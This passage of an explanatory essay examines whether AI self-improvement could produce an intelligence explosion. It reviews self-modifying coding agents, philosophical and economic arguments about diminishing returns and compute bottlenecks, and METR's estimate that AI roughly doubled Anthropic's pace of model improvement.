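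*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers two other approaches. Live-SWE-Agent, from 2025, rewrites its tools while working on a task, so it doesn't need a separate period of evolution. The Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent by its descendants' performance as well as its own. This makes sense if the aim is to find agents that produce better agents, because the best programmer in the archive may not produce the best descendants.

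Letting a system edit more of the process removes some human choices, but it also makes mistakes more damaging. A bad rule for selecting agents can spoil every later generation, not just one agent as a bad tool does. An outside test that the agents cannot edit guards against this, but the people who chose the test still decide what counts as better.

### Faster in theory and faster on a chip

An AI system might find an algorithm that is faster in theory but does not speed up its own training. Training consists mostly of multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. The ordinary method needs about n^3 multiplications for two tables with n rows and n columns. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found one that needs about n^2.81. Later researchers brought the exponent down to about 2.37, but nobody trains models with those later methods, because they are faster only for tables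 too large for any real computer to handle.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where Strassen's method takes 49. In October 2026 OpenAI published a much bigger advance, a method found by AI that multiplies two n × n tables in about n^2.25 operations. The next month the company published a proof that no method can have a lower exponent, as Andreas Maier reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026).

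An exponent describes how the work grows with the size of the tables. It leaves out a constant, c, which can be enormous. Yampolskiy warns that such hidden constants can reverse the order of two algorithms in practice. The new method is faster than the ordinary one only if:

c × n^2.25 < n^3, so n > c^(4/3)

Large language models use tables with roughly 16,000 rows. At n = 16,384, the new method does less work if c is below about 1,450. If c were a million, it would do less work only above 100 million rows. One table of that size, at a byte per number, would take up 10 million gigabytes, more than 6,000 times as much as all of Kimi K3's weights.

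There seem to be no published timings of OpenAI's method on real chips, so nobody outside the company can say whether it will ever speed up training. Even a small constant factor might not be enough to make it faster in practice, because AI chips have special circuits for the ordinary method, and clever methods tend to need extra additions, more movement of data and more precise numbers.

The 23% speed-up in Gemini's training code, by contrast, came from dividing the work into pieces that suited the chip, with no advance in the theory of multiplication. A mathematical advance in a system's own arithmetic, even the solution to a famous problem, is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to make the system cheaper to train. If someone finds a practical version of the new multiplication method, though, the possible gain is far larger than 1%.

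### Whether an equal can build a superior

In *Self-improving AI*, J. Storrs Hall (2007) distinguishes an AI's ability to build another AI as intelligent as itself from the ability to keep improving without limit. An AI as intelligent as the people who built it would have the first ability but not necessarily the second, which Hall calls "universality". Hall asks whether any system has it.

He gives several reasons for doubt. Chimpanzees learn, but they will never build an artificial chimpanzee, however long they work on it. People largely stop changing once they mature. Over fifty years, programs meant to improve themselves had stopped making progress, including Eurisko, a well-known attempt from around 1980. And a learner needs a bias towards certain kinds of answer to learn quickly, which makes it worse at finding other kinds.

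On the other hand, evolution is also a search that might have stalled at single-celled life, but it went on to produce brains. Hall finds the example of science most persuasive. Individual scientists get stuck in their ways, but the scientific community has kept making progress, with no obvious upper limit. If people can build one human-level machine, they can build a community of them.

Hall concluded that unlimited improvement is possible but would require a community of AIs at the level of research scientists. He thought an average human mind might be just below the level needed, and expected early human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". That prediction now looks wrong, since programming is among the things AI does best, but he still seems right that research ability is required.

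Because AI systems are cheap to copy, a community of them is easy to assemble, but perhaps not the kind that Hall had in mind. Science gets unstuck because people have different biases. Ten thousand copies of the same weights have the same blind spots and may all overlook the same idea. The Darwin Gödel Machine gives some support for this worry, because it did far better with a varied archive of agents than when it always worked on the newest one. Developers can add variety by giving copies different instructions or by using models from several companies, though nobody knows how much this helps with research.

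Yampolskiy also reports Hall's later argument that an AI should earn money and buy improvements rather than make its own, since it could hardly compete with a company like Intel. The argument is sound for a single machine in a large economy, but less convincing for the thousands of copies that an AI company runs, because improving AI is that company's business.

Yampolskiy sets out a supposed proof that self-improvement is impossible. It fails because it treats anything a system might eventually learn as something the system can already do. The proof starts by assuming that a program cannot solve a certain problem. If the program could rewrite itself and then solve the problem, the argument goes, it could have solved it all along, which contradicts the assumption. By the same reasoning, a child who cannot yet read could never learn to, because learning would show that the child could read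 from the start.

### Improving parts and sustaining the whole process

Klainerman accepts that AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine improve parts of their own machinery, but he argues that improving components under human direction is radically different from setting up a process that sustains itself. Living things reproduce and evolve without scientists redesigning them. The AI equivalent would keep improving given only computing resources, power and data, and he does not think present systems are close to this.

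This accurately describes the published experiments. In each case, people chose the goal, wrote or selected the test, and decided how much computing power to use. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran for two weeks without human intervention, but its underlying model and set of tasks were fixed.

Conitzer questions how much the distinction matters. In October 2026 he took part in a working group on recursive self-improvement, whose members soon found they disagreed about what the term covers. People might still be needed for some steps in building the next model while AI does the rest and greatly speeds up the whole process, which Conitzer thinks is already happening. Or AI might do all the work while people only supply hardware and approve each stage. This process would not be self-sustaining in Klainerman's sense, but the people might no longer understand what they were approving.

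Whether an AI system is improving its own design depends on what people contribute. If they supply the important ideas, AI is a powerful tool and the pace of progress still depends on them. If they supply only money and approval, then for forecasting purposes the system is improving its own design, even though someone could switch it off.

Klainerman expects the important ideas to keep coming from people for the foreseeable future. Current systems improve at goals that people give them, and he asks what goal a program could have followed to discover calculus or the theory of evolution. One reply is that natural selection had no such goal, yet it produced the people who discovered both. Another is that AI research is an easier case than physics because a developer can state in advance that the goal is lower error for the same amount of computing.

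The history of training recipes partly supports Klainerman. The largest gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured came from a new architecture, the Transformer, which a system that could only refine existing parts would have missed. But the Transformer's inventors recognised its value from its scores on ordinary translation tests, which a program could also have run. The hard part was thinking of it, and Conitzer says he has seen AI come up with new research ideas in his own field, economic theory. Nobody has yet published a case of an AI system inventing, without human guidance, a change to the training recipe as important as the Transformer.

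## Whether each improvement makes the next one easier

An intelligence explosion requires each improved AI system to find another worthwhile improvement to its design. Researchers tend to use up the easiest ideas first, so later improvements are harder to find. But better AI systems are also more productive at research. Whether self-improvement speeds up or slows down in the long run depends on which effect is larger.

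### The proportionality thesis

Good's argument assumes that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. This thesis is stronger than the extension premise, which covers only AI surpassing the cleverest human. If the thesis is true, a machine that is 10% more intelligent than its designer can design one at least 10% more intelligent than itself. At that rate, intelligence grows 2.6-fold in ten generations and a hundredfold in 49.

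Chalmers also gives an example of how the thesis could fail. A 10% increase in intelligence might allow only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. However many generations follow, intelligence never exceeds this multiple of its starting level:

1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21

If the first generation raises intelligence by 10% and each later gain is half the one before, the total gain is about 21%, most of it in the first two generations. Progress can also stall when the gains shrink more slowly. If each gain is nine tenths of the one before, intelligence levels off at 2.65 times its starting level. If the nth gain is 10% divided by n (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), there is no upper limit, but intelligence takes more than 600 generations to double.

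Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion. He replies that small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in what people design. For example, Alan Turing helped invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that high returns would last through many rounds of improvement. He adds that Turing's advantage was in design ability, and that many of his contemporaries may have been more intelligent but much worse at designing machines. Both objections are sound. Despite the word "always", Chalmers allows that the thesis might hold only for certain kinds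 of system and for a limited number of steps, such as a hundred. But one example from the 1930s and 1940s is little evidence even for that weaker claim.

Whether the thesis holds also depends on how one measures intelligence. Chalmers points out that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, such as a logarithmic one. Economists avoid this problem by studying something easier to measure, such as how much computing a task takes.

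### A model of research that feeds on itself

The usual starting point is an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it in roughly this form:

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ ÷ A^β

For AI, A is the efficiency of the software, meaning how much useful work it gets from a given amount of computing. I is the research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The other two symbols represent the opposing effects:

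- λ is the return to more research effort. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort makes progress 2^0.6, or about 1.5, times as fast. It is usually below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work.
- β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same researchers make progress only 71% as fast each time efficiency doubles.

With a fixed number of human researchers, progress slows whenever β is above zero. Suppose instead that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When their efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research, so I grows in proportion to A. The equation becomes:

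growth rate of A ∝ A^λ ÷ A^β = A^(λ − β)

Progress therefore speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. The table shows how long it takes to reach a given efficiency if the first doubling takes three months.

| Gain in efficiency | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = β | λ = 0.5, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| 1,000-fold | 22 months | 30 months | 42 months |
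| 1 million-fold | 34 months | 60 months | 125 months |
| 1 billion-fold | 39 months | 90 months | 290 months |

Each doubling takes 7% less time than the last in the first case and 7% more in the third. The difference between the cases is modest at first but eventually becomes enormous. Even in the third case, where progress is slowing, efficiency rises a thousandfold in three and a half years. For the first few years, the pace of progress when AI takes over the research may therefore matter more than whether λ is slightly above or below β.

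In the first case, all the remaining doublings fit into a finite time, so efficiency becomes infinite after 45 months, which is impossible for any real process. Thorstad gives the example of a well-known 1960 model of world population, which fitted the past but reached infinity in 2026, whereas the world actually has about eight billion people. Such a curve can describe growth for a while, but something has to stop it. Davidson and Houlden's model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* therefore includes how far software is from its effective limits.

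### Estimates of the ratio

Progress speeds up if the ratio λ/β is above 1. Researchers can estimate this ratio from history without knowing λ or β separately. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate, the growing research effort must have just made up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which means that:

λ/β = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

Tadepalli, for example, estimates that AI efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year while the staff of leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold. In natural logarithms, these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, a ratio of 1.07. This ratio means that each doubling of research effort made AI 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain needed to keep progress from slowing.

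For the American economy as a whole, Erdil and colleagues estimate a ratio of only about 0.25. At that rate, doubling productivity takes 16 times the research effort. Estimates for software are higher. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, concludes that AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown. Tadepalli compares these results with others, including two by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill:

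| Source | Field | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Tadepalli | AI efficiency on fixed tasks | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Forethought | Several areas of software | not given | 1 to 4 |

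Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values both above and below it. The data are also weak, partly because it is unclear exactly what to count as research effort. For chess programs, it could be the few people who work on the best ones or everyone who works on game-playing software. In a new field the smaller group usually grows much faster, so counting only that group gives a lower estimate of the ratio. Research computing has grown along with staff, so some of the progress credited to people may be due to more experiments.

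Separating λ from β is harder still. Erdil and colleagues had 66 years of American data, but research effort and productivity rose so closely together that, for separating λ from β, the data gave only about as much information as three independent observations. They could not even rule out that λ was zero, which would mean that more research effort had no effect. The separate values matter because the ratio alone does not determine how quickly progress accelerates. A ratio of 1.2 could come from a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.5, as in the first case above, or from 0.12 and 0.1, in which case each doubling would take only about 1% less time than the last.

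Tadepalli also objects that the standard model treats quantity as a substitute for quality. It implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's first GPT models. To avoid this, Tadepalli separates efficiency, which is how much research AI does per unit of computing on tasks it can already perform, from capability, which is the share of research tasks it can perform at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only people can do eventually hold up research, whereas improving capability alone spreads the same computing over more tasks.

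In this model, progress accelerates indefinitely only if the returns on capability and efficiency improvements are both above 1. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, so efficiency is the likelier obstacle. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of simulations that varied the inputs over their plausible ranges. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are too poor to estimate that. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency is improving. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

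### The computing that experiments need

The calculations so far include labour as the only input to research. AI research also needs chips to test ideas, so if a laboratory gains a million artificial researchers but no more chips, their experiments may have to wait a long time. Economists commonly model this constraint in two ways.

The Cobb-Douglas form multiplies the inputs together, each raised to a fixed power. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, whose title refers to an Anthropic model, Ryan Greenblatt estimates:

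speed of research progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour here means how fast each researcher works. Doubling the number of researchers helps less than doubling their speed. On Greenblatt's central estimate, an exponent of 0.55 for labour, doubling the speed of progress with fixed compute would take 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5, times the labour. He considers exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would require between about 10 and 2.7 times the labour. He also attributes about a third of AI progress to larger training runs, which faster researchers do not provide. Doubling the speed of AI progress as a whole would therefore take about 5.3 times the labour on his central estimate.

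This raises the threshold for acceleration. If more labour is worth only 0.55 as much as more of everything, progress speeds up only if 0.55 × λ is greater than β, so λ/β has to exceed 1.8. Of the central estimates in the table above, only the one for language models is above 1.8.

The other form, constant elasticity of substitution or CES, allows the inputs to replace each other more or less easily:

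F = (γ × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

F is effective research effort, K is research compute, L is labour, and γ sets how much weight compute gets. The important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution. When σ is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. When it is below 1, the scarcer input sets a ceiling. Cobb-Douglas is the case where σ equals 1. The table shows how much research effort grows if labour multiplies while compute stays the same, with equal weights:

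| Labour multiplied by | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 1,000 | 250,000 |

The three columns are fairly close for a tenfold increase in labour, but for a millionfold increase one laboratory becomes only twice as productive and another becomes 250,000 times as productive. Data from laboratories where labour has grown modestly are therefore of little use for predicting what automation would do. Greenblatt likewise limits his formula to increases of less than about thirtyfold.

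Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If compute becomes cheaper relative to researchers' wages, a company that can easily replace researchers with chips should buy many more chips per researcher. They estimated σ from the size of this response.

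Their basic version gave an estimate of 2.58, which implies that chips and researchers can easily replace each other. They then tried a version in which research needs experiments nearly as large as the latest models. Chips became cheaper, but models grew so fast that each of these experiments became more expensive. This version gave an estimate of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

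If σ is above 1, the original condition applies, so λ only has to exceed β. If σ is below 1, research effort reaches a limit, and progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find over time. Whitfill and Wu think this is implausible, because if ideas did get easier to find, human researchers alone could have produced an explosion.

They are rightly cautious about both results. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this means assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

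Forethought replies to the compute objection that better software lets experiments need less computation. If a new training method produces the same model with half the computation, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. This reply works if small or older models are good enough for testing ideas, but not if each test must be nearly as large as the newest training run. The developer will use the better method to train a more capable model on the same chips, so a test of that size will take as many chips as before.

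Gundlach and colleagues found that some inventions help mainly at large scale, which is a reason to worry. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better recipes stop raising capability once they need more training compute than is available. They also suggest a more hopeful explanation, that researchers looked for recipes that work at large scale because they expected more compute every year. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for different ones.

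### Thorstad's case against fast growth

Thorstad's target is the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and gives four further reasons to doubt it:

- **Ideas get harder to find.** American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, and less than one in the 2000s.
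- **One bottleneck is enough to slow everything.** If engineers can speed up nine tenths of an algorithm but not the rest, it can never run more than ten times as fast.
- **Growth runs into physical limits.** Chipmakers already struggle with heat, the cost of factories, and transistors only about ten times the width of an atom.
- **Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power.** In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential increases in computing have brought at best linear gains.

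Thorstad rejects the suggestion that artificial researchers would escape the first problem. He argues that it comes from the questions being studied, not from the researchers, because any sensible researcher finds the easy answers early.

He is right about that, but progress need not slow, as his own example of computer chips shows. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in the chip industry fell 18-fold, while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling every two years, or about 21 times in all. Each doubling therefore took roughly 15% more research effort than the last, and companies had to hire the extra researchers. If the chips themselves had done the research, each doubling would have provided about twice as much labour, when the next doubling needed only about 15% more.

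A simple argument that Eliezer Yudkowsky made in 1996 shows how much this feedback could matter. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years of research, and that the researchers are programs running on the newest chips. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and the series adds up to four years. If each doubling also takes 15% more work than the last, the series becomes:

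2 + 1.15 + 0.66 + 0.38 + … ≈ 4.7 years

Diminishing returns at the chip industry's historical rate would therefore delay the result by only about eight months. (Yudkowsky later marked the essay obsolete, and Chalmers notes that physics rules out an infinite series of doublings.)

A defender of Thorstad can answer that chip research also requires building and testing, which faster thought cannot shorten. If this takes a year for every new generation, speed can double at most once a year, and the explosion becomes ordinary exponential growth. Such a delay is realistic for chips, since a new plant takes years to build. For software, the delay is the time needed to train a new model, which can be months. Forethought accepts that training time would slow progress but argues that better training methods could also shorten the runs. A developer can choose a shorter run, but gives up some capability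 by doing so.

Thorstad's bottleneck argument depends on how far success at some tasks can make up for failure at others. In Tadepalli's model, if AI can do 90% of research tasks and people have to do the rest, even unlimited AI labour speeds up research by a factor of at most:

0.1^(−1/(1 − σ))

Here σ measures how far research tasks can replace one another. A company might, for example, make up for a shortage of good human judgement by testing far more ideas. If tasks cannot replace one another at all, σ is zero and the limit is 10, the same as Thorstad's. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, the limit is about 370. A bottleneck still limits progress in both cases, but a 370-fold speed-up would be hard to describe as a failure to take off.

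The comparison with chess is weakened by the fact that chess ratings are logarithmic. A player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about ten times as much as the opponent, and each further 400 points multiplies that ratio by ten again. Steady gains in rating therefore mean exponential gains in the odds of winning. Thorstad can fairly reply that nobody has shown whether ratings or odds better correspond to the power to redesign AI, and that people who predict an intelligence explosion ought to show this.

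On the available evidence, Thorstad has a good case against being confident that growth would continue through many orders of magnitude. The historical estimates cover a limited range of progress, and λ, β and σ could all change as the easy ideas run out. But diminishing returns alone do not refute the prediction, because the model already includes them.

### Yudkowsky's argument from brains

Yudkowsky made a more developed case for high returns in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He asked how much better a mind becomes at thinking when it works on improving that ability, and looked for evidence in human evolution.

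Natural selection turned an ape into a human in several million years, a short time for evolution. The human brain is only a little over three times as large as a chimpanzee's, yet people can do science and many other things that no chimpanzee can. If each step up in intelligence had needed far more brain tissue or far more rounds of selection than the last, the process should have slowed to a halt. Instead, brains kept growing for most of that period. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, so natural selection would not have kept enlarging it unless extra intelligence continued to help our ancestors survive and reproduce.

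Yudkowsky also pointed out that economic history leaves out the most important feedback, because people invented writing, science and computers with roughly the same brains. If technology has grown exponentially without any improvement in the researchers themselves, it might grow faster still once they improve too. This is a strong reason not to treat past economic growth as a ceiling. It also agrees with the model above, in which the same values of λ and β give slowing progress with a fixed number of human researchers but can give accelerating progress with artificial ones.

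The argument from evolution is less secure. Much of the difference between people and chimpanzees may come from language and accumulated culture, which let each generation start from what earlier ones knew. Today's language models already learn from that store of knowledge, so they may not get the same jump again. Like Chalmers's example of Turing, the evolutionary evidence covers only a limited range of intelligence. It runs from apes to humans, so it is weak evidence about the returns beyond that. Yudkowsky presented the subject as an open problem and called for more careful models. The software estimates are more direct evidence about AI, and they suggest that ideas get harder to find, though perhaps slowly enough for an intelligence explosion.

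### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues turn the threshold into something that AI companies could measure. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without more human researchers or more computing power. It requires:

return to research × research effort gained per point of capability × points gained from efficiency > 1

They measure capability in points on Epoch AI's combined index of many tests. Efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so they set the return to research at 1. Judging by past models, doubling a model's effective compute adds about 4.5 points, which makes the last factor 6.5 in the units of the formula. The remaining factor is the proportional increase in research effort from each extra point of capability, and it therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

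Their rough estimate for the period since early 2025 is 9%, based on a survey figure they think is probably too high. On this estimate, the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. They add that it has been getting stronger, and that an average for the whole period could hide a much higher recent value.

Crossing the threshold might also bring only a temporary period of rapid progress. If AI can improve only some parts of training, the other parts limit the total speedup, as they did when AlphaEvolve sped up Gemini's training code. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as with faster low-level code. But some of that code cannot get much faster. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's top speed can at most double its speed.

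AI progress could also accelerate even if better software alone would not make the feedback self-sustaining. Companies earn more money from better models, which pays for more chips, and these allow more experiments and larger training runs. This adds to the feedback from better software, but it can go no faster than companies can build factories, data centres and power stations.

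## How much AI is speeding up AI research

Anthropic, OpenAI and their rivals already use their own models for much of their research. If this speeds up the research a lot, their models should be improving faster than before. Outsiders see only the models a company releases, so in the autumn of 2026 METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, sent a team into Anthropic to examine its internal records. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI.

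### METR's assessment of Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It held about fifteen interviews with staff and reviewed data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

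METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests. Such an index gives each model one ability score and each test one difficulty score, which puts models that took different tests on the same scale. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they had risen since.

| Estimate | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
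|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the earlier rate, making nearly two years of progress in one. METR gives two possible reasons why the figure drops to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 overstates the acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than other developers do, so 1.9 could still be right.

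It also matters whether progress became steadily faster or jumped once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone would fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with no change in pace before or after. The scores of unreleased models, which METR included, do not fit that pattern. A forum user, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate fits the data quite well. The jump could be a one-off gain, whereas one would expect faster growth afterwards if better models were speeding up the research. On this reading, the acceleration is lasting but smaller than the headline figure.

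METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that about 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the faster progress of late 2025, but was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Outsiders cannot check the 80%. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. The missing material includes estimates of how fast training recipes are improving, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public can see a graph of faster progress but has to trust METR's explanation for it. In METR's favour, Mowshowitz notes that its team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration.

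One weakness of the index is that Anthropic's models now get nearly everything right on many of its tests. Those tests can no longer show much improvement, so the comparison depends more and more on the few that remain hard. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, for example, describes a test in which a model has to reproduce published research results from the original code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically solved the test fifteen months later. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

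### How much faster the researchers must be working

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves far more than twofold:

1. Training compute, the other part of effective compute, is growing no faster than before, so recipes must be improving at more than twice the old rate. Cotra's estimate is 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 times because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.
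2. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If labour and chips matter equally, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in recipes, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so it takes more and more labour just to keep up the new pace. After several months, Cotra thinks, the researchers may need to be working about ten times as fast as they would without AI.

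She means that each researcher would do ten days' work in a day, which would achieve much more than hiring ten times as many people. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, close to her figure.

Her conclusion is very sensitive to the size of the acceleration. Let G be the new pace of progress divided by the old one, and s the share of the old progress that came from better recipes. Then:

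speed-up in recipes = (G − 1 + s) ÷ s

If s is two thirds, recipes must improve 2.5 times as fast to double the overall pace, which is the bottom of Cotra's first range. The table applies the same formula to other values in METR's assessment, then squares the result as in Cotra's second step, but leaves out the third step.

| Overall pace compared with before | Recipe improvement | Researchers' labour |
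|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.5 times | 2.1 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.9 times | 2.4 times | 5.5 times |
| 3 times | 4 times | 16 times |

So the figures that METR would find unsurprising are compatible with researchers working twice as fast or sixteen times as fast. Cotra herself says that a speedup substantially above or below tenfold is plausible. The argument shows convincingly that the effect on researchers is larger than the effect on progress, but finding out how much larger would require a better measurement of progress.

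### What code and surveys suggest

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, started from a figure reported by Anthropic. The company had said that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day into its shared programs in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Writing eight times as much code does not mean doing eight times as much research, because researchers also have to think, plan experiments and interpret results.

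Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that AI does nothing for the other half of the job. In the simplest economic model, their output then rises by the square root of eight, or 2.83 times. He also tried the more general CES formula, in which σ measures how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of other work:

| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Speed-up in research work |
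|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 times |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

The last column hardly changes, because the eightfold figure already reflects how people chose to use their time. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time on it, so AI must have made coding enormously faster for them to produce eight times as much code, and they have more hours left for other work. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of their time on it, and a much smaller speed-up per hour is enough to produce the same output. Kwa considers the first row implausible, since Anthropic's researchers surely spend more than 3.5% of their time coding.

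The larger doubts are about whether a line of code is worth what it used to be:

- **AI may write longer code for the same job.** In METR's trial in early 2025, developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the speed-up in research falls to about twofold.
- **Much of the new code may be barely useful.** Kwa's colleagues generate things they would never have written by hand, such as a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on one another.
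- **People may code more because they enjoy it.** The model assumes that researchers divide their time in whatever way produces the most research.

When Kwa also allowed for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code, he got 2.33 to 2.66 times. His central estimate is about 2.5. He says that others at METR disagree, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person has.

This is well short of Cotra's tenfold. Some of the difference is because Kwa's data end months before METR's assessment, and some is because he assumes AI helps only with code. If AI also made the rest of the work 1.3 times as fast, his main estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

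Kwa's figures also imply a smaller acceleration than METR found. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour, researchers who work 2.83 times as fast find better recipes 1.77 times as fast. If a third of progress comes from larger training runs, overall progress in the spring of 2026 was about 1.5 times as fast as it had been. In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic's code per person was only 2.5 times the old level, which implies a speedup of about 1.2 by the same reasoning. Help with coding therefore seems too small to explain an average speedup of 1.9 over the whole year. Either AI was already helping with more than code, or something else also sped up progress, or 1.9 is too high.

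Asking researchers how much AI speeds them up is easier but less reliable. In METR's 2025 trial, open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39% (METR 2026). The same developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. METR thinks developers probably gain more from AI now, but its later data are weak because lower pay affected which developers took part and because it is hard to time a task when someone is running several agents at once.

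In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, engineers and researchers said that AI had made them three times as fast (the median answer) but had raised the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times. People can do low-value tasks much faster without achieving much more. According to Kwa, Anthropic's own staff gave a median estimate in March of four times as much output. METR (2026) criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic staff for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic also counted a missing answer as a "no". The twelvefold speed-up that Cotra mentions comes from the same kind of informal judgement, so it adds little support to her estimate.

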